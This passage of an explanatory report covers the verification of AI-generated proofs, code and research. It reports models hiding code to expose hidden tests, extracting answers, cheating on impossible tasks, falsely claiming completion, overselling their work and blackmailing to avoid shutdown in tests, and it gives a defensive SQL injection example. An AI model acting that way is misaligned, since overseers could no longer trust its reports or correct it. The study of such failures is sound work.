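The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that it can. About 10,000 AI agents working together had found a proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof.

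The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI's proof establishes two of them, C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published result is narrower than the announcement had suggested. Lean checks the proof against whichever version it is given, so readers have to compare that version with the official wording.

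On the day OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, nobody outside the company had verified it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from the 166-page paper, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "is not written for humans."

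OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Clay Institute requires two years to pass after publication, so it couldn't recognise the result before September 2028 in any case. By the end of 2026, a machine had verified the proof and specialists had informally accepted it, but the institute had not recognised it.

The NPR interviews also show that a referee who works through a written proof usually learns why the theorem is true and can spot where the method might apply next. Formal checking leaves this out because the kernel only checks whether the proof is valid.

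### More proofs than referees

In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result came with a Lean proof. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

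Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. If each family has one main result, about 215 had only a written proof. At the pace of First Proof's second round, refereeing those would take more than 300 days of expert work. The actual time would probably be longer, because First Proof limited its proofs to 12 pages and chose referees to match each problem.

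Early corrections showed why the work is necessary. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody identified a sign error in a proof, and Techno-Science counted 14 others that OpenAI had revised. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because some revisions may only have clarified conditions, and specialists can't have read most of the manuscripts closely in so short a time.

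International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that would each be a major result, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. At the time of the release, mathematicians had not confirmed the claims, and the independent panel that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. Reports of the release give no figure for how many wrong proofs the company's own screening missed.

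Ordinary journals face a smaller version of the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Few preprints come with a formal proof, so referees have to read the argument.

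## Code: tests, review and security

Few programs come with a formal proof. Programmers usually run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the ones they expect. A collection of these comparisons, called a test suite, takes some effort to write but almost none to rerun, so developers use test suites as verifiable rewards when they train models to write code.

### What a passing test leaves open

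Suppose that a shop wants a function that takes a customer's name and returns that customer's orders. A programmer or a model writes this in Python:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The second line pastes the name into a database query. The function passes both tests in its test suite. One checks that it returns two orders for "Ana", who has ordered twice, and the other checks that it returns none for "Ben", who has never ordered.

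The function is still wrong. If the customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early, and the function crashes. If someone types `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the request becomes "find the orders where the customer is blank or 1 equals 1". Because 1 always equals 1, the function returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection.

More tests would eventually expose the crash. If one customer in 200 has an apostrophe in their name, there is about a 95% chance that none of ten randomly picked names has one, and it takes about 600 names to have a 95% chance of including one. Testing with customers' names will never expose the injection, because only an attacker would type a name that exploits it.

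The function may also do the wrong job. The shop may have wanted only unpaid orders, or it may have two customers called Ana. The tests will still pass if the person or model that wrote them misread the request in the same way as the one that wrote the function, which is a particular risk when one model writes both. Tests of inputs and outputs also don't measure maintainability, meaning how easily the next programmer can understand and change the code.

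### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard measure of AI programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then check the patch. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and others passed before it and should still pass.

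Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

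In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One description mentions a single bug in a function that solves equations, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time.

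A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look harder to solve than it is. Suppose a model writes a correct fix in 80% of its attempts, but only a quarter of those fixes use the function name the test requires. The model passes 20% of the time, so the problem's solving difficulty appears to be 0.8 when it is 0.2. Sets of problems chosen because models fail them therefore contain a disproportionate share of faulty ones. If someone had used the 138 problems that gave o3 trouble as a "hard" set, more than half of the set would have been faulty.

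The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, which looks too low even if the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since a wrong patch that passes doesn't count as a failure.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looks for lenient tests with a tool called PatchDiff, which generates extra tests on which a passing patch and the developers' fix behave differently. An incorrect patch must differ from a correct fix on some input, but a patch that differs isn't always wrong, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. The paper concludes that the benchmark's tests are weak.

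Models could pass some of the overly strict tests by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added to the software, Django, around version 4.1. On problems like this, the score partly measures memory of the published code.

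OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken.

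The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was that the tests checked too little, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Faulty tests can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

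### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

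METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

All three rows use the same model and the same attempts, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate the model's ability, because they don't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work.

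Even the lowest figure would be too high if METR had missed some of the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and the highest is well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes, called pull requests, to merge into the official version. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code.

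The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore scaled its results so that a 68% acceptance rate counted as 100%. On that scale, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval.

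The 68% also shows how noisy the maintainers' verdicts are, since these fixes had previously been judged good enough. The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small, and the audit covered problems that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are likely to be more common.

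METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes in more detail the faults that tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The staff estimated that a passing pull request needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The sample is very small, and the estimates are rough and come from people who don't maintain the projects. A developer might still find these pull requests helpful, but training that rewards passing the tests would give all four full reward despite their faults.

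Tests that come with a patch may not test it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered a sufficient improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them is no evidence of a real improvement. SWE-bench avoids this problem by including tests that fail before the fix.

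### Reviewing more code than before

If tests miss so much, someone has to read the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how human review changed at a mid-sized software company after June 2025, when its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools in different months, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtract the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This removes trends that affected everyone, but not the effects of anything else developers changed when they adopted the tools.

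The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI and the rest to company-wide trends. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Human review became less common and less thorough:

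| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

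The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures don't capture defects or maintainability.

The merge rate is weak evidence because it depends on review, which had become more lenient. The revert rate is better evidence, but developers revert a change only after noticing a problem. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty, and developers noticed and reverted half of them. If 40 are now faulty and developers notice a quarter, they still revert 10. The study therefore can't show whether reviewers were accepting more faulty code.

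Open-source AI projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports on 224 organisations with public code on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review, and this share barely changed after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as operators of fleets of agents.

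Reviewers treat AI-written code with more suspicion. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept new human-written tests without further explanation if the automatic checks had passed, compared with 61.5% for AI-written tests. The extra suspicion can be reasonable, since a passed check is weaker evidence when the author is wrong more often or makes subtler mistakes.

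Suspicion of AI-generated code can also lead people to reject good work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers gave no comment or review when they closed most of the pull requests they had marked as AI slop, and that they sometimes closed one only because the code looked AI-generated. This saves them work, but nobody learns how many of the rejected changes were correct.

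Some developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI reviewers improved the quality and speed of their work. All 24 interviewees had heavy review loads, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. As an extreme case, the paper quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Whether that is safe depends on how many faults the automatic checks miss, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

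### Security

Users often run into ordinary bugs, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody looks for it. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer send a server a short message, state its length, and get the message back. The server didn't check the stated length, so anyone could send a few characters, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords.

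One of the project's developers had reviewed that code, and anyone could read it, but the flaw remained from the feature's release in 2012 until April 2014. Once researchers described it, an administrator could confirm it by sending a single message to their own server.

The shop's function has the same imbalance. One typed name proves that the function is unsafe. The programmer can stop that attack by sending the name separately from the request, so that the database treats it only as data. This doesn't prove that the function is safe, because it would have to withstand every input an attacker could choose.

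Tests of ordinary use are a poor training signal for security. The unsafe version of the shop's function and the repaired one both return Ana's two orders, so they earn the same reward. Developers could add a second model that attacks the code, and penalise code when an attack succeeds but not reward it when attacks fail, much as Xu and colleagues trained only on failed answers. The remaining flaws would still tend to be the ones that the second model misses.

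### What a proof about software covers

In formal verification, somebody writes a precise specification of what a program should do and proves that the program meets it on every input, rather than running it on examples. For the shop, the specification might be that, given any name, the function returns exactly the orders under that name and changes nothing. A proof would rule out both the O'Brien crash and the injection, provided that it describes the database's behaviour accurately.

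But the specification doesn't mention who may see the orders. If any visitor to the website can call the function with the name "Ana", the function leaks her orders even though it is provably correct. Somebody has to think of the access rule before anyone can prove that the program obeys it. Lean statements that miss the intended meaning have the same weakness, but a security requirement can be missing without anything in the specification looking wrong.

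Proofs have worked well for the properties they cover. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr used randomly generated C programs to test compilers, the software that translates code into instructions for a processor. They found errors in every compiler they tested. The errors in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, were all in parts that the proof didn't cover. They found no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of computing time.

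Such proofs have taken a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof for seL4, an operating system core written in about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The specification had about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the program. A mathematical theorem is usually much shorter to state, so it takes much more work to check that a software specification is the right one.

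The proof also assumed that the compiler, the processor and some low-level code worked correctly. Researchers exposed the limits of such assumptions in 2018 when they disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. The processors computed the right results, but differences in timing revealed secret data. A proof about a program's results doesn't rule out such leaks unless it also covers timing.

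AI systems that write long Lean proofs in mathematics could also make proving software correct much less work. Somebody would still have to read the 4,900 lines of specification, decide whether the assumptions hold on real machines, and think of any requirements missing from the specification.

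## Open-ended work: research, strategy and other matters of judgment

There is no test for whether a software specification leaves out anything important. A reviewer can only think about it, and other competent reviewers may disagree. Many decisions in research and business are like this.

### Unclear criteria and unreliable judges

Bowkis and colleagues borrow from Leike the idea of a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

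People also use "fuzzy" to mean hard to check. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post about testing AI systems, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether somebody has reached it. These two problems can occur separately:

| | People judge the result well | People judge it badly, or can't judge it yet |
|---|---|---|
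| **Clear criteria** | Whether a chess player has won | Whether a forecast for 2050 is right |
| **No clear criteria** | Whether a photo shows a bus | How far ten related studies show that an AI system is safe |

Nearly everyone can recognise a bus, but nobody can write exact rules for what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, because readers can judge it reliably without being able to say precisely what makes it good. This is true of the prose but not of the facts in it. Someone who hasn't read a book can tell whether a summary of it is well written, but not whether it is accurate.

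Some people hope that models trained mostly on verifiable tasks will also become good at matters of judgment, and models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues answer that developers could train models directly on people's opinions of writing. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that skill will spread to tasks on which people's opinions are unreliable.

Weighing safety evidence is one of those tasks, since reviewers who accept every study can still misjudge how much the studies have in common.

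The forecast for 2050 doesn't fit the spectrum well. Everyone may agree on what would make it right, which is half the definition of a crisp task, but nobody will be able to verify it for decades.

### Five reasons why checking is hard

"Hard to check" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
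| It costs a lot | Rerunning a large experiment | More money, or checking a random sample |
| Few people have the expertise | A new result in string theory | Training more experts, or explanations that others can follow |
| Experts disagree | Whether a paper deserves publication | More reviewers, or an agreed standard |
| People are wrong in the same direction | Whether ten safety studies are independent | A different procedure, or evidence that doesn't rely on the same judgment |
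| The answer takes years to arrive | Whether a business strategy will make money | Waiting, or using early signs |

Cost is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 answers and each takes $500 to check. Checking all of them would cost $5 million, but checking 60 at random would cost $30,000. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the chance that all 60 would turn out right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So if all 60 are right, that is good evidence that few of the 10,000 are wrong, though it doesn't show which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

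In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) count healthcare and large-scale engineering among the fields where checking an answer takes a lot of resources. They tested a filter that needs few resources. It takes many answers from a model and keeps the one whose last part the model wrote with the least uncertainty. This improved the selection of engineering designs by 20% over taking a single answer. On problems that a model nearly always got wrong, there was no good answer to select, so they gave the model hints or an expert's rubric.

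Hiring more people may not make up for a lack of expertise. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with the job split into small tasks and AI systems debating the main points in front of them.

Disagreement among experts is at least visible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If both committees accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would reject about three quarters of the other's choices. The reviewers therefore shared a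 standard, but a loose one. More reviewers per paper would make the verdicts more consistent.

Adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate when a shared bias makes each reviewer more likely to be wrong than right. The majority of 11 independent reviewers is right about 75% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if a shared bias lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%. The verdict may also look more trustworthy, because biased reviewers often agree.

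Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges more carefully and using structured group discussion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They expect these steps to fall short because human judgment has limits that better organisation can't remove.

### A long-range forecast

In March 2016, Grace (2016) asked readers for concrete tasks that AI couldn't yet do, so that AI researchers could predict when it would. Her example of a task that AI had only just achieved was winning a five-game Go match against one of the best human players. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists the tasks in the survey. One is to translate a text in a newly discovered language as well as a team of human experts, after learning from only a single document in both languages.

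A researcher asked when a project will succeed can answer "not before 2040" in a few seconds. An earlier success would refute the forecast at once, but nobody can confirm it until 2040. Training a model on the result would be impractical, because the developers would have replaced the model many times by then.

Even in 2040, one result would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because someone who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong if it doesn't happen. An overseer needs roughly 80 resolved forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time. The overseer needs more if the forecasts depend on each other.

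Some errors in long-range forecasts can be caught before the outcome is known. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2040 has made a mistake, whatever happens. An overseer can also score forecasts about next month, but skill at those may not transfer to forecasts about events decades away. Developers take a similar risk when they train models on easier stand-in tasks.

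### Which research is easier to evaluate

Research combines all five difficulties, in proportions that vary by field. Carlsmith sorts it by the evidence available to evaluators. In what he calls "number go up" domains, evaluators can judge success by a single measurement, such as how well a model predicts the next word of internet text.

In normal science, such as biology or physics, evaluators also ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of answering them, because experiments can contradict a theory and mathematics can expose an invalid step. Fields with less of this help seem weaker to him, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

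Conceptual research, such as philosophy or political argument, has neither kind of help. People think about a question, argue and reach a view, but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith believes these fields have made some progress, but their disagreements are wider and harder to resolve than those in the empirical sciences.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on tests and try to lower that rate. They can also do something close to normal science, for example by training a model to hide a goal and then testing whether a detection method finds it. Unlike neuroscientists, they can copy what they study, alter it and repeat the test. Conceptual work includes describing how a future system could become dangerous, and judging whether many pieces of evidence together make a case that a system is safe.

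A piece of research can also become easier to evaluate. In 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision, people had to judge the idea mostly by thinking about it. Later researchers could test it on language models.

Carlsmith adds that evaluators rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. Somebody who can't follow a string theory textbook may trust it because of who wrote it and how. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself. They might make up for the missing evidence by studying how the system behaves on tasks that people can check, or by examining its internal workings.

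He therefore proposes automating the empirical part first. AI researchers could then run many experiments on methods of supervision, and people could use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. He acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run on questions like those in philosophy, which have few agreed answers to test against. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances, though people would still have to judge whether that system was safe.

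The weak point of this plan is the boundary between the two parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for situations that make another model misbehave. Even in this seemingly well-defined task, the system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous response and what to report. Most of these decisions probably matter little individually, but if copies of one model make thousands of them, they may all be biased in the same direction.

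### Errors that reviewers might miss

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people also write flawed research, but they expect the flaws in AI-written research to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others.

Models may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer who read only the results might not notice. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so information could also leak in ways much harder to spot than a file name.

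A third reason is the volume of work. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a faulty assumption, while 500 papers form 124,750. Papers by the same model are more likely to share one because they come from the same training. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that research on much more capable systems may use arguments that people can't follow, so reviewers couldn't find the errors at all. This is more speculative because those systems don't exist yet.

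Current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations by the models' developers on programming tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes, from its author's experience, AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These examples don't show how often reviewers accept misleading work, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

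### Can research correct its own mistakes?

Scientists have often made mistaken judgments that lasted a long time before being corrected. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that expert agreement can be wrong and that further work can correct it. They think correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is harder to test a hypothesis decisively.

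The 18 years between the experiment and the theory did little harm. But developers might wrongly judge a powerful AI system safe and deploy it, and it could do harm before anybody discovered the mistake. This is the strongest argument in the paper, because it applies even if AI systems make no more mistakes than people do. But it applies mainly to the final decision about a dangerous system. Researchers who are wrong about whether a training method reduces deception in a weak model can find out a month later and lose only that month.

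In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike gives evidence that correction has worked so far. Several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or deceived people, and most would blackmail somebody in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. He reports that new training data aimed at behaviour like this blackmail reduced it to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. For his main measurement, one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. He calls this method very imperfect, though the best available. He also calls the current situation alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

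Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. But he doubts that automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. Researchers could write a rubric for good research and keep refining it as models learn to exploit it. They could also let models try many ideas without much judgment, keep the interesting findings, and have models replicate them many times. He adds that decisions of taste take up only a small part of researchers' time.

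Replication is a good way to catch chance results, but if the experiment's design rests on a mistaken assumption, every replication will repeat the mistake. Filtering for important findings requires somebody who can recognise them, which is itself a fuzzy task. How long a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since a team can choose a question in an afternoon and spend a year on it.

### Two research questions given to AI agents

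Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents handle such decisions. They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about how language models adopt different personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data.

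Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. Kirgis and colleagues fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Most of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The human experts still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

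An automatic check for reproducible results might well have passed both papers, but the reviewers could judge whether the results supported the conclusions. In the paper about tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The other paper's reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits it tested by hand and to have chosen its methods after seeing the results. Both reviewers also compared the work with earlier research and found little that was new.

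Scoring qualities like these automatically requires deciding in advance what evidence would answer the question. That decision was part of the agents' task, and they made it badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents proposed ideas similar to the original authors' first ideas, but rejected the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests.

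The agents also failed to meet some clear-cut requirements. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which a simple program could have checked, and the conference would have rejected them for it without review.

The reviewers in this experiment could be biased, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had answered the same questions themselves in another way. Two papers are also a very small sample. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of the same failures. Other experts could confirm the problems that the reviewers named, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed tests, by reading the papers.

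The grading took days, while the original research had taken months. This fits the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which Leike also set out in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But the reviewers could judge the agents' work in such detail partly because they had already spent months on the same question. If an overseer has to study a problem for that long before they can check an answer, checking saves much less work than it would if it took only the days of grading.

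### AI systems as reviewers of research

The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper reviewed the drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the paper drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, an AI tool from Stanford.

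Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between producing research and judging it, which developers could use in training. They also point out that both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times, so the experiment can't measure how often the AI reviewers would reject good research.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports how an automatic reviewer called SAR, apparently the same Stanford tool, judged human-written papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. SAR favoured 76% of 100 papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 52% of 100 that it had rejected, counting verdicts such as "borderline accept" as favourable. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so at these rates it would accept about 41% of the papers that SAR favoured, compared with 32% of papers chosen at random. Some of SAR's apparent mistakes may be the conference's,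 given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

SAR also reviewed papers written by AI agents, and favoured 41% of those by Claude Code, 13% of those by Codex and 5% of those by Kimi Code. Even the best group did worse than the rejected human papers, consistent with the verdicts in the smaller experiment. SAR may therefore be useful for telling weak groups of papers from strong ones, but training a model on its verdicts would often reward papers that human reviewers had rejected.

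None of these tests of AI reviewers measured how well a reviewer recognises a question worth asking. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without human help on the research. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had compared these verdicts with human decisions. During development, the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that set its research area, so whoever wrote those sentences was still partly judging what to study.

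## What "hard" meant in experiments that train on easy problems

Developers who can't reliably judge an AI system's research or safety arguments could train it on tasks that people can supervise and hope that the skill carries over. The evidence that this might work comes mainly from experiments in 2023 and 2024, in which "hard" meant different things.

### Questions sorted by how hard they are for people

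In their 2024 study, Hase and colleagues compared a language model fitted to easy questions with the same model fitted to hard questions and with the same model given no examples at all. Their measure, supervision gap recovered (SGR), is:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, its SGR is 8/10, or 80%.

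Hase and colleagues define hardness by people's ability to label the data correctly, but they didn't measure how often people got these questions wrong. They used seven substitutes:

- the school grade of the question
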